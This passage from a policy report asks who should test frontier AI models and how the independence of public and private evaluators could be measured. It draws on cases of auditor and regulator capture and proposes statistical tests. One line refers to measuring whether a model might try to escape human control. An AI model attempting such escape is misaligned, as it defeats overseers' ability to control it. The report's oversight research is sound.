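The most systematic attempt to divide the work between public and private testers is *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues. They examined nine systems of inspection, eight in the United States and one in the EU: aircraft safety, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, the rating of financial securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, in power grids and at defence contractors. For each they scored seven factors as high, medium or low, using a rough measure for each one:

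| Factor | Measure |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the risk | Length of international technical standards, and the share still in preparation |
| Harm to outsiders | Severity and likelihood of the relevant accident in an official risk register |
| Cost of verification | How invasive the inspection has to be |
| Sensitivity of information | Strictest official classification of what the inspector must see |
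| Market concentration | A standard index of how far a few firms dominate |
| Specialised skill | Typical salary of a suitable expert |
| Public attention | Number of news search results |

Stein and colleagues call an inspection "critical" when it scores highly on the first four factors. Public bodies tended to do more of the work where inspections were critical and a few firms dominated the market. In aviation, public officials help write the tests, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private laboratories collect and judge the evidence, while the government mostly supervises them.

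From this pattern they derive a three-step procedure. A government first asks how critical a check is. If it is critical, a public body should do it or appoint someone else to do it. For less critical checks, the government then asks who already has the staff, skills and access to do them efficiently, or could acquire them cheaply. Finally, it matches each task to the auditor whose strengths fit it.

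Under this procedure, who should run an AI test depends on the test. Stein and colleagues want public bodies to be directly involved in testing whether a model with its safeguards off could help someone make a biological weapon, because that work requires secret information and deep access and has no settled method. Private firms under public supervision could check whether a company has a proper system for managing risk, or run standard sets of questions. The public bodies would need hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU. At aviation's ratio of public inspectors to industry revenue, the American AI industry would have needed 600 to 900 inspectors in 2024. At the ratio for medical devices, it would have needed 100 to 200. UK AISI's staff numbers are within the lower range, while those of the EU AI Office's safety unit are well below it.

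Stein and colleagues tentatively recommend direct public testing for governments that share their view of the risks. On a scale from 1 to 3, averaged over the factors, company accounts scored 1.4 and nuclear cybersecurity about 2.7. Advanced AI could score anywhere from 1.7 to nearly 2.9, depending on how dangerous and concentrated the industry turns out to be, so the scores alone don't show whether AI is more like accounting or nuclear power.

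They also acknowledge that they did not measure how well any of the nine systems worked, and did not show that the factors caused the division of work. They assumed that inspection works well when the inspector's strengths match the task. Their study therefore describes what governments do, which may differ from what works. Aviation scores highly for public involvement, for example, but the American regulator had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX before two of the aircraft crashed.

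Stein and colleagues treat public bodies as potentially very independent because they face public scrutiny and the companies they inspect neither choose nor pay them. This definition covers commercial conflicts of interest well but largely leaves out political ones, so a ministry that badly wants its country's AI companies to succeed could still count as independent.

### The case for private auditors

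In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, should do most of the auditing under public oversight. They say companies would then not be assessing themselves, and the system would not rely entirely on governments having enough expertise, staff and speed. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes decisions about safety.

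Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance. Auditors at the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, rely heavily on what the company tells them, while auditors at the highest could rule out any serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the leading developers soon be audited at the second level, and say that nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth. Even a good private audit in the next few years would therefore involve some trust in the developer.

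To protect independence, the proposal would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between auditing and the industry. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would check the auditors' work and could revoke their accreditation. The government would have final approval over the non-profit's standards. The model for this body is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the United States created in 2002 to supervise the auditors of listed companies.

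Having several auditors also avoids concentrating power in one institution. In June 2026 a few officials paused CAISI's public reports with a single instruction. If five private firms had been testing the same models, the officials would have had to stop all five, and at least one firm would probably have objected publicly. The protection is weaker if all five need accreditation from the same body, because a government that controlled that body could pressure them all at once.

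Accounting is an imperfect model for AI, however. An accountant checks a company's books against detailed, existing rules. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not make standard claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. An AI auditor therefore has to rely more on judgment, and a conflict of interest can bias the verdict more when fewer rules constrain it. This supports Stein's view that public bodies should run the tests that are least standardised, at least until better methods exist.

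Both proposals give private firms routine work and governments a supervisory role, and Robert Trager of Oxford is an author of both papers. They disagree mainly over the deepest tests of the most dangerous abilities. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would probably gain work from a large private market. That gives them a conflict of interest, though it doesn't make their argument wrong.

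### What the new laws require

American legislators have begun to set up licensed auditing, mostly without settling who should choose the auditor. Kalkar and colleagues list the main laws and bills as of October 2026, including these four:

| Law or bill | Must developers have an audit? | Who approves auditors? | Rule on independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, enacted September 2026 | No | State Government Operations Agency | Applicants must demonstrate independence, expertise and documented methods |
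| Illinois SB 315, enacted July 2026 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Not specified | Auditors must be competent and "financially independent" of frontier companies |
| FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress July 2026 | Very large frontier developers, every six months | Commerce Department | Assessors need a licence issued through the department |
| Ohio HB 628, introduced December 2025 | No | State attorney general | Assessors must be independent of the AI industry, and can lose their licence if they are not |

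California's law gives auditors official status but doesn't require developers to use them, so a company can choose to be audited only when it expects a good result. Connecticut's pilot scheme goes further by letting a company that passes an audit use the result as supporting evidence if someone sues it. This makes audits more attractive, but it also gives companies another reason to look for an auditor who is likely to pass them.

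The Illinois law is stronger because large developers cannot avoid the audit. But Charnock and colleagues quote a clause that requires the developer to "retain" the auditor, which suggests that the company will choose and pay the auditor. If so, "financially independent" must mean something narrower than taking no money from the company, such as owning no shares in it. Under the same clause, the auditor checks whether the developer complies with that part of the law, which includes publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks. An auditor could truthfully report compliance without testing whether the company's latest model was dangerous.

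The FRONTIER AI Act would reduce the companies' control over who qualifies as an assessor but give more power to the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI and used export controls against Anthropic in June. An assessor that expected to renew its licence with the department might hesitate to criticise a developer the administration favoured, or to clear one it disliked. A private assessor would therefore face much of the political pressure that CAISI faces.

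Companies can also try to influence the standard that auditors apply. Anthropic has proposed a bill to Congress. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the government would act under the bill only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of a catastrophe that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. Even a completely independent auditor would have little effect if hardly any finding could meet the threshold for action.

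### Separating who pays from who chooses

Developers profit from the risks that auditors examine, so it is fair for them to pay for the audits. They can pay without choosing the auditor. The main ways to arrange this are a levy, a pooled fund and random assignment, and a government could combine all three.

A levy is a compulsory charge set by law, so a developer could not stop paying it after a bad report. The PCAOB collects one from listed companies and broker-dealers, and drug companies have paid fees towards the American regulator's review of their products since 1992. A levy of 0.1 per cent of sales on developers with combined sales of £66 billion would cover UK AISI's entire annual budget. If the charge depended on the number of models released, the body receiving it would gain from every launch. A charge based on the developer's size would avoid this, although the body's income would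 still rise with the industry's.

A levy protects against political pressure only to the extent that ministers cannot control the money. It can free a body from the annual budget, but whoever approves the rate can threaten to lower it. A levy could also fund government testers as easily as private ones. Stein and colleagues recommend funding both from a mix of taxes and industry fees, so the levy by itself is not an argument for private auditing.

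**A pooled fund** puts the companies' money under an administrator who hires the auditors. Kalkar and colleagues would keep the administrator's management separate from the body that licenses auditors, and give companies no role in running the fund or selecting auditors. A committee whose members serve fixed terms would assign the work. Auditors would be paid for completing agreed stages of an audit, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more faults. Part of the money would be set aside for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original auditor could veto. A company could challenge the choice of auditor only by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications.

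This would remove most of the commercial pressure that comes from the audit itself. An auditor might still want to please a developer that bought other services from it, so Kalkar and colleagues would forbid auditors from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. That could cause problems for today's evaluators, some of which also sell monitoring tools.

However, the administrator would be an obvious target for political pressure. This can happen even to a body that is formally outside government, such as the PCAOB. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves the PCAOB's budget and appoints its board, and in 2021 it removed the chairman a few months after a change of president. The social media company Meta avoided government control by putting $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board that reviews its decisions on users' posts. This protects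 the board from politicians, but it still depends on Meta, the company it judges, for further money.

**Random assignment** means drawing the auditor by lot from a list of qualified firms. Suppose the list has eight firms and two are lenient. A developer that can choose its auditor will pick a lenient one every time, but a draw gives it one only a quarter of the time. If it needs two audits a year, each with a separate draw, the chance that both auditors are lenient is one in sixteen. Strict firms also survive, because they get as much work as the others. Experimental evidence from another industry suggests that changes of this kind can make auditors more accurate.

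A public draw is hard for a politician to rig, but whoever controls the list of firms can remove the two or three most outspoken ones before a fair draw. Random assignment also needs a reasonable number of capable auditors, and for the hardest tests there may be only three or four. If two of those have recently worked for the developer, only one or two remain. Kalkar and colleagues instead propose rotation or competitive selection among qualified firms, which makes it easier to match skills to the task but gives the selectors more discretion.

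Private auditors paid from a pooled fund raised by a levy, and assigned by a draw, would probably be better protected from developers than UK AISI is now, if the law also forced developers to give them access. Much of that advantage would come from the right of access, which Parliament could also give to UK AISI. Protecting private auditors from the government is harder, because some of the most dangerous tests require classified information, and the auditors' staff would need security clearances that only the government can grant. Kalkar and colleagues suggest it may be wise to keep the licensing body outside government, but leave the problem of political and ideological conflicts to further research.

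## How has the independence of inspectors been measured in other fields?

The best evidence that auditors report more honestly when the companies they audit no longer choose and pay them comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Economists have also looked for bias among bank supervisors, patent examiners and securities lawyers, all of whom work for governments. Each study compared an inspector's verdict with another one, such as a second reading from the same chimney or a second regulator's rating of the same bank. AI testing allows some of these comparisons, but mostly in a weaker form.

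### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat that are likely to pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly audit. The state's High Court introduced the system because government inspections seemed to be failing. The auditor, usually a private firm, visits the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the state regulator. The factory chooses the auditor and pays the fee.

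The system had formal safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for false reports. But factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

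Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. It covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to hire private audit firms. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
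- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges back-checked a random fifth of the readings. A back-check is a second, independent measurement of something an inspector has already reported on. The engineers arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
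- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The auditors whose readings were furthest from the back-checks got 35,000 rupees per plant, and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also back-checked plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare reported pollution with actual pollution under both systems.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke, while back-checks found that 59 per cent did. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. The table gives the share of particulate readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit.

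| System | Auditors' readings | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely passed about 29 per cent of readings. The new system cut false passes by about 80 per cent, though the table shows that some auditors still misreported their figures.

Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. These firms reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. So the improvement came from auditors who had been filing false reports becoming more truthful, not from honest auditors replacing them.

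Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings spread). Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent where it was over ten times the limit, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. More accurate inspection therefore reduced pollution mainly where a penalty was likely to follow, and it may have less effect on companies when the inspector is a body like the UK's AI Security Institute, which cannot impose penalties.

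Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but no comparison group received all the changes except the bonus. The experiment lasted only two years, and they acknowledge that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. Private firms did the audits under both systems, so the experiment did not directly test whether public inspectors are more honest than private ones.

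The measurement was possible because there was a true value to check against. Dust in a chimney is a physical quantity, so two competent teams with the same equipment should get similar readings. Some AI tests come close to this. If a tester reports that a jailbreak works on 78 per cent of requests, a second team can run the same prompts on the same version of the model and count. But the most a model could do with a skilled user cannot be measured directly, and testers have only the best score so far. If a second team gets a higher score under the same conditions, the first figure was too low, but a matching score does not show that the first was right.

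### Two supervisors at the same bank

Two regulators are usually hard to compare because they examine different companies. A regulator that seems strict may just have worse companies to examine, and a company may have chosen the regulator it expected to be lenient.

Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, compared the ratings that state and federal supervisors gave the same state-chartered American banks from 1996 to 2010. Since a 1994 law, the two supervisors have taken turns examining most of these banks, with an examination every 12 or 18 months depending on the bank's size. Their turns follow a schedule, whatever condition the bank is in. Both apply the same rules and rate the bank from 1, the best, to 5.

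Federal supervisors made 62 per cent of the downgrades and state supervisors made 38 per cent. For downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse, which signals real concern, the federal share was 69 per cent. State supervisors made 55 per cent of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal downgrades. The gap was widest in the score for a bank's management, where supervisors have the most discretion. Some banks also began adjusting their books in the two quarters before a federal visit, so the true difference in strictness may be larger.

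The rotation shows that the two supervisors differed but not which was right, so Agarwal and colleagues looked at what happened to the banks. More banks failed in states whose supervisors were more lenient than the federal ones. An individual bank was also about 40 per cent more likely to end up in severe distress if the gap between its supervisors was one standard deviation wider. This suggests that the state supervisors were too soft, though states differ in many other ways. In the abstract of the version published in 2014, also called *Inconsistent Regulators*, they write a little more cautiously that the inconsistency "may" make regulation less effective.

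State supervisors seem to have been lenient with banks mainly to protect the local economy. When unemployment in a state was one standard deviation higher, the gap between state and federal ratings was about 50 per cent wider. A shortage of resources mattered too, since states that spent more of their budget on training examiners were less lenient. Examiners' hopes of a job in banking did not seem to explain the leniency. The researchers collected their CVs from a networking website and found that supervisors were tougher in states where more examiners later moved into finance, perhaps because those states had better examiners.

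These results support the worry about governments that both test AI and count on it for growth. The state supervisors were public officials, and the study found no sign that corruption or job offers explained their leniency. They appear to have been lenient because a harsh verdict might have led to local job losses. The parallel is imperfect because a bank closure immediately harms the town, while a critical report on a model may do a country very little harm.

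State regulators objected to the study. American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* reports that one of their biggest concerns was that two of the study's four authors worked in the Federal Reserve system, which supervises some of these banks. That is a conflict of interest, and outsiders cannot easily repeat the analysis because bank ratings are confidential. But the authors had no influence over which banks later failed, and the failures fit their conclusion.

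AI testing has nothing like this rotation. The British and American institutes have tested some of the same models, but they published the results jointly and gave no overall ratings to compare. There are also far too few cases, whereas the bank study averaged over thousands of examinations, so one unusual bank or careless examiner made little difference.

### Public regulators that live on fees

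A public regulator can depend on the companies it supervises for money, much as a private auditor does. State bank supervisors charge fees that rise with a bank's assets, while the two federal supervisors in the study receive nothing from banks for examining them. Agarwal and colleagues had no fee records, so they used bank size as a substitute. State supervisors were more lenient than federal ones, and the gap was about 30 per cent larger for a bank one standard deviation above average size.

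This would be expected if fees made supervisors lenient, but it has at least three other explanations: large banks employ more local people, are harder to understand, and can more easily afford to switch to another regulator. The study can't separate these explanations.

Official inquiries into the 2008 financial crisis found that lenders' ability to switch regulators was a real danger. In 2007 Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency funded by fees from the savings institutions it oversaw. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, as cited by Agarwal and colleagues, Countrywide moved because one of its existing regulators was looking harder at its property appraisals and another disliked a type of loan it sold. The same office supervised Washington Mutual, which had $300 billion in assets and became the largest bank failure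 in American history. A congressional investigation blamed the failure largely on delayed action, which it traced to inconsistent oversight by the office and the federal deposit insurer. Congress later abolished the office.

A public regulator can face the same problem as a private auditor if the companies it supervises can take their fees elsewhere. Inquiries can show how this happens, because investigators can demand internal documents and question officials. But they are a poor guide to how often it happens, because they follow failures and leave out fee-funded regulators whose banks stayed solvent.

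UK AISI, CAISI and the EU AI Office do not depend on fees from AI developers, so this test cannot be applied to them yet. If governments introduce a levy, the Countrywide case suggests that the main question is whether a developer can avoid it by choosing another regulator. Even without fees, a developer that has some choice over which governments see its model before release can favour the one that causes it the least trouble.

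### Patent examiners and the firms that hire them

The strongest evidence that the revolving door biases public officials comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Its examiners decide whether to grant patents, and many leave after a few years for law firms that apply for patents for inventors. An examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a new patent attorney can earn up to $160,000. Each official letter about an application names both the examiner and the law firm, so each knows who the other is.

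*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked more than a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired those examiners. According to *Granted patents a result of revolving door*, a blog post by the law firm Boult, the study covered over 10,000 examiners, about 1,000 of whom left to join law firms. The patent office sends each application to a group of specialists and assigns it within the group almost at random, so an examiner can't easily pick out strong applications from a favoured firm.

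Patent examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents to the firms that later hired them. An examiner who approved 60 of every 100 applications from other firms would have approved about 68 to 71 of every 100 from a future employer. Patents granted to a future employer also received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations from later patents, a common sign of lower quality. This suggests that the examiners applied a lower standard to these firms, not that the firms submitted better applications.

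A sceptic could still argue that cause and effect run the other way. Perhaps some examiners happened to like a firm's work, and the firm then hired the people it had got on well with. Chicago Booth's *Should We Stop the Revolving Door?* makes a similar point, that the data alone cannot show that examiners approved more applications in order to get a job. Tabakovic and Wollmann ran three further tests that make this explanation less likely:

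- Examiners were also more generous to firms that might have hired them but didn't. Grant rates were 6.2 to 11 per cent higher for firms in the same postal area as the eventual employer.
- The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners.
- Examiners who later left tended to find jobs near their old university, and they had granted more patents to firms in that area. Examiners who stayed at the office showed no such pattern. A person's choice of university comes before any dealings with a law firm, so those dealings can't have caused it.

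Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that an unspoken understanding, or just a social norm, could produce the same pattern in the data without anyone having made a deal. They also warn against concluding that officials should have to wait before taking such jobs. A waiting period could discourage talented people from joining the office, and the hope of a good job later may make examiners work harder.

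### Securities lawyers who became tougher

Lawyers who sue companies for the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also often move to private firms, where they defend similar companies. *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) sets out two opposite predictions. A lawyer who wants a job at such a firm might go easy on its clients to win favour, or she might be especially aggressive to show her skill.

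The evidence fit the second prediction better. Treasury & Risk's *SEC’s Revolving Door Poses No Great Problem* (2012), which covered an early draft of the study, reports that the researchers examined the records of 336 SEC lawyers in civil cases between 1990 and 2007. Lawyers who later joined firms that defended clients against the SEC had been more likely to name chief executives as defendants or refer cases to the Justice Department for possible criminal charges.

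The study only includes cases that reached court, so it would miss a case that a lawyer dropped early as a favour to a future employer. Michael Smallberg, an investigator for a watchdog group, told The New York Times, in *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC employees long before an investigation reached court. He did not dispute the findings, but doubted that one study could track every way the revolving door might affect the agency. A few years later, Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, still called the research on SEC enforcement staff inconclusive.

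The two studies may disagree because the employers wanted different things. A law firm that applies for patents gains directly each time an examiner grants one, while a defence firm gets paid whether or not the SEC is tough on its client, and may well want to hire the opponent who gave it the most trouble. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) likewise reports that published research reaches different verdicts on such moves at different agencies. The evidence on credit-rating analysts, who work for private companies, is mixed. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe one study in which analysts gave slightly higher ratings to companies they later joined, and another in which analysts who made such moves were more accurate overall.

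An AI tester who hopes to join a developer resembles both the examiner and the lawyer, because the developer gains from a mild report but also wants to hire people who can find faults. We can't tell from either study which of these matters more. The pay gap between a government AI safety body and a developer is also much wider than the gap between the patent office and a law firm, so any temptation is probably stronger.

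Both studies depended on career records. No AI safety body publishes these for its testers, but the bank study shows that researchers can assemble rough ones from public CVs. The small number of AI evaluations is a harder problem. A patent examiner decides hundreds of applications, largely alone, while AI evaluations are done by teams. A bias of 15 per cent is easy to detect across a million patents but would be undetectable across the few dozen models that UK AISI tested in its first two years.

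### From Stigler to degrees of capture

In the classic account of regulatory capture, published in 1971, the economist George Stigler concluded that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation and that regulators design and run it mainly for the industry's benefit. He reasoned that people try to influence a rule only when they have enough at stake. Suppose a rule would earn one company £50 million and cost 50 million people £1 each. The company will pay lobbyists and experts to argue for the rule, while hardly anyone will spend an afternoon opposing it to save £1. Over many such decisions, the regulator hears mostly from the industry.

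Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies this argument to AI. He expects large technology companies to shape any rules written specially for them, and concludes that courts should mostly rely on general law, such as the law on fraud and negligence.

Stigler's account predicts the direction of the pressure better than its strength. Even the patent examiners, who had a clear motive to favor their future employers, rejected many of those employers' applications. Later scholars, among them Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, therefore treat capture as a matter of degree. They call capture strong if the public would be better off with no regulation, and weak if the industry's influence makes regulation worse but the public still gains from it. They also argue that governments can prevent or limit capture. The Gujarat experiment is a good example of how much changing incentives can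 help.

By this standard, an AI testing body that softened some of its reports would be only weakly captured as long as it still found faults that companies then fixed. But it could do more harm than good if its reports reassured people about a dangerous model they would otherwise have distrusted.

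## Which tests would show whether AI safety bodies are independent?

A claim of independence is testable only if some possible result would count against it. The claim about public AI safety bodies has three versions of different strength, and each leads to a different prediction.

- (a) Public evaluators have no financial stake in a model's release. This is false if a body's income rises with a developer's sales, or if anyone who tests a model owns shares in the company that made it.
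- (b) They are less biased than company safety teams. If so, when both judge the same model with equal access, the company's mistakes should favour its own product more than the public body's mistakes do. The claim fails if the two lean equally far, or if the public body leans just as far towards alarm.
- (c) They have no conflicts of interest at all. CAISI's conflicting duties already disprove this. A weaker version could still be true, namely that the conflicts don't change the findings. It fails if reports become milder when a company gives money, hires a tester or comes from the tester's own country.

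Researchers could check these predictions in seven ways. Each has a main confounder, something other than bias that could produce the same result.

### A checklist of protections

The easiest test is to read the laws, budgets, testing agreements and staff rules that apply to each body. A body that depends on the goodwill of ministers or companies would get a "no" on most of the questions below. A body gets a "yes" only if a law or published rule provides the protection, because a minister can drop a custom at any time.

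| Question | UK AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the head protected from dismissal over a finding? | No. The institute has no founding law | No. Officials removed one director after four days | No protection specific to the office is apparent |
| Is the budget secure for several years? | No. £66 million a year, set by the government | No. $10 million a year, with no founding law | No. It is part of the Commission's budget |
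| Can the body demand access to models? | No | No | Yes, since August 2026, within limits |
| Can it publish without political approval? | No guarantee, though no general halt is known | No. Officials paused its public reports in June 2026 | No guarantee is apparent |
| Are there public limits on companies' power to review reports? | No. The detailed terms are unpublished | No. The agreements are unpublished | None apparent for test reports |
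| Do ethics rules cover testers, with public declarations? | Partly. Testers' declarations are not public | Partly. Most declarations are confidential | Partly. Only the outside scientific panel's are public |

Neither UK AISI nor CAISI gets a full "yes" on any test, and the EU AI Office gets one. Britain has considered a Frontier AI Bill that would make evaluation compulsory, but it had not passed by early 2026, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). Compulsory evaluation alone would change only one of UK AISI's six answers.

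The main confounder is that bodies with similar rules can behave differently. UK AISI and CAISI have nearly the same answers, yet UK AISI published critical reports on American models in autumn 2026, while CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November. Practice can also change without a change in the formal rules. For example, ABC News described a request for CAISI's staff to report informally to the White House.

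The checklist therefore measures how easily somebody could put pressure on a safety body. That is enough to judge independence in appearance, but (b) depends on whether anyone gave in to pressure.

### Comparing verdicts on the same model

To test prediction (b), a company, a public body and a private evaluator would each assess the same models. Researchers would collect their results and record which version each team tested and how much time and access it had. Raters would then score how worrying each result was, without knowing which team had produced it. If the public body is less biased, it should be harsher than the company in most of their disagreements, and later evidence should usually support it. If it is no less biased, the disagreements should split about evenly.

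Disagreement between test results shows very little about independence on its own. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected over 100,000 published test results. For 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, 94 of 181 sets of results differed by more than 5 per cent. Most of these organisations had no obvious reason to skew their figures, so differences this common probably come from method. Developers also make their results hard to check. On benchmarks that both developers and outsiders had reported, developers gave none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, while outsiders gave about a sixth of them.

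Researchers would have to fix their scoring rule before seeing results. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how test conditions affect measured safety, found that the choice of scoring method could create or reverse an apparent safety finding.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers compare a company's and a public body's judgments of 20 models. The two agree on 13, and the public body is harsher on six of the other seven. This pattern is weaker than it looks. The sign test, a standard check, ignores the agreements and treats each disagreement as a coin toss, as it would be if neither side were generally harsher.

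Seven tosses can come out in 2⁷ = 128 equally likely ways. Exactly six are heads in seven of those ways, and all seven are heads in one. A result just as lopsided in the company's direction would have been equally striking, so the total is doubled:

p = 2 × (7 + 1) / 128 = 0.125

Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven one time in eight. Researchers usually want a probability below one in twenty, so this result is inconclusive. If the public body were harsher in nine of ten disagreements, p would be 2 × (10 + 1) / 1,024, or about 0.021, which is low enough for most researchers to accept the difference as real.

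A reliable test needs many more models than this. If a public body were truly harsher in three-quarters of disagreements, researchers would need about 30 disagreements to have an 80 per cent chance of a p-value below 0.05. At seven disagreements for every 20 models, they would have to compare about 86 models. Government and company results are both available for only five American models. These give at most two clear disagreements, over Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards and, for the American testers only, o1's hacking ability. The public testers were harsher both times, but if each side were equally likely to be harsher, two disagreements would go the same way half the time.

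Even nine out of ten would not prove that the company was biased. Government specialists in weapons or computer security might be better at finding certain faults. The company might also have given them an early version with weaker safeguards than the one its own team described.

More often, poor access makes even an honest public body look lenient. Testers need more than access to models without safeguards. In 2024 the AI Security Institute also asked for the ability to retrain models and for regular technical discussions with the company's own testers.

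One remedy, proposed by Charnock and colleagues, is to give evaluators working inside a company the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, and to require the company to explain any refusal. If public testers had such access, researchers could attribute fewer of the remaining differences to unequal access.

A private evaluator provides another check. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, has published some reports on unreleased models separately from the developers. If an evaluator like this agreed with the public body against the company, the disagreement with the company would be less likely to come from one team's unusual skill, although the two evaluators might agree because they use similar exercises.

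Researchers would still have to find out who was right. A year later, they could check whether customers had broken the safeguards that one side called strong, or whether the model had done what the other side said it could not do. If later evidence mostly favoured the company, the public body's harshness would count as a bias towards alarm. This check would never settle many of the disagreements, so the final comparison would include fewer cases than the first.

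### Before and after a deal, a hire or a loss of access

Gifts, hires and refusals of access have dates, so researchers can compare a body's reports on the company involved before and after each one. They should also check its reports on other companies over the same period. Otherwise they might attribute a change to a gift when the body's reports on every company changed.

In February 2026, the government announced a £5.6 million contribution from OpenAI to UK AISI's Alignment Project. To test whether the gift affected the institute's reports, raters could score the reports' severity from 0 to 10, with the companies' names and the dates removed. In an invented example, reports on OpenAI's models average 6 before the gift and 4 afterwards, while reports on other companies' models go from 6 to 5. The one-point fall for the other companies may reflect better safeguards across the industry,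 which leaves one point that the gift might explain. If the institute is independent, this remaining difference should be close to zero.

Besides severity, researchers should record how many days pass between a model's launch and the report, and what share of tests lead to a report, because pressure might delay or block a report without changing its wording.

In the titles and summaries of its publications, UK AISI named one OpenAI model before the gift and two between then and October 2026. Both later reports, on GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, were critical, which gives no sign that the money softened its reports. But three reports are too few to compare averages or establish a trend.

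Researchers could make a similar comparison for CAISI, using the June 2026 order to pause its public reports as the dividing line, but they would have almost nothing to compare from after the order.

The main confounder is that these events do not happen at random. A company may offer money because it already has a good relationship with a testing body, or because it has just improved its safeguards and expects good results. Researchers also have many events to choose from, including memorandums, partnerships, appointments and the institute's move to the Cabinet Office. If they look at enough of them, they will find one that happens to be followed by a run of mild reports. Researchers should therefore publish their list of events, and the number of months they will examine on each side, before they read the reports.

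### Career records and the severity of findings

If the hope of a job affects testers, those who later join a developer should have judged its models differently from colleagues who did not. Researchers could check this by comparing testers' verdicts on the same model, if they knew who worked on each test, what each person concluded and where they went next. If testers are independent, the two groups' verdicts should not differ consistently. Milder verdicts from future employees would suggest favouritism, while harsher ones might mean that they wanted to show off their skill, as some American securities lawyers may have done.

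The main confounder is that a tester who admires a company's safety work may both rate its models favorably and want to work there, even if the prospect of a job never influenced a rating. Researchers could partly address this by checking, as the study of patent examiners did, whether testers also gave more favorable ratings to companies that might have hired them but didn't.

Owning shares in a company is a separate influence on testers. Kalkar and colleagues want to bar anyone from evaluating a company if they or an immediate relative directly owns shares in it. Researchers should at least analyse testers with such holdings separately, so that they do not mistake the effect of shares for the effect of job prospects.

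The small number of verdicts is again a problem. Suppose ordinary testers pass a model's safeguards in 60 per cent of cases and future employees do so in 69 per cent. Researchers would need about 440 separate verdicts from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. No AI safety body has tested close to that many models.

Researchers could get a larger sample by studying how individual answers are scored within each test. When a model half-answers a dangerous question, someone has to decide whether the answer is harmful. UK AISI has used language models to grade many answers automatically, but it calibrated these graders with scores from human experts. An outside researcher with access to those scores could check whether experts who later joined a company had been more lenient with its model's borderline answers. The answers would have to come from several models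 and many experts, because even a hundred scores from one expert could reflect only that person's leniency.

### How little silence shows

Studies of published reports miss whatever a body has not published. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, released in May 2026, states that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Yet CAISI appears to have published no full report on an American model since its renaming in 2025. The lack of such reports is weak evidence that the centre's testers are protecting American companies, as a simple calculation shows.

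Imagine that there are only two kinds of testing body. A candid one publishes every serious fault that it is allowed to publish, and a timid one never publishes any. An observer starts out thinking that a particular body is equally likely to be either. The other numbers are also invented:

- The body tests ten models a year.
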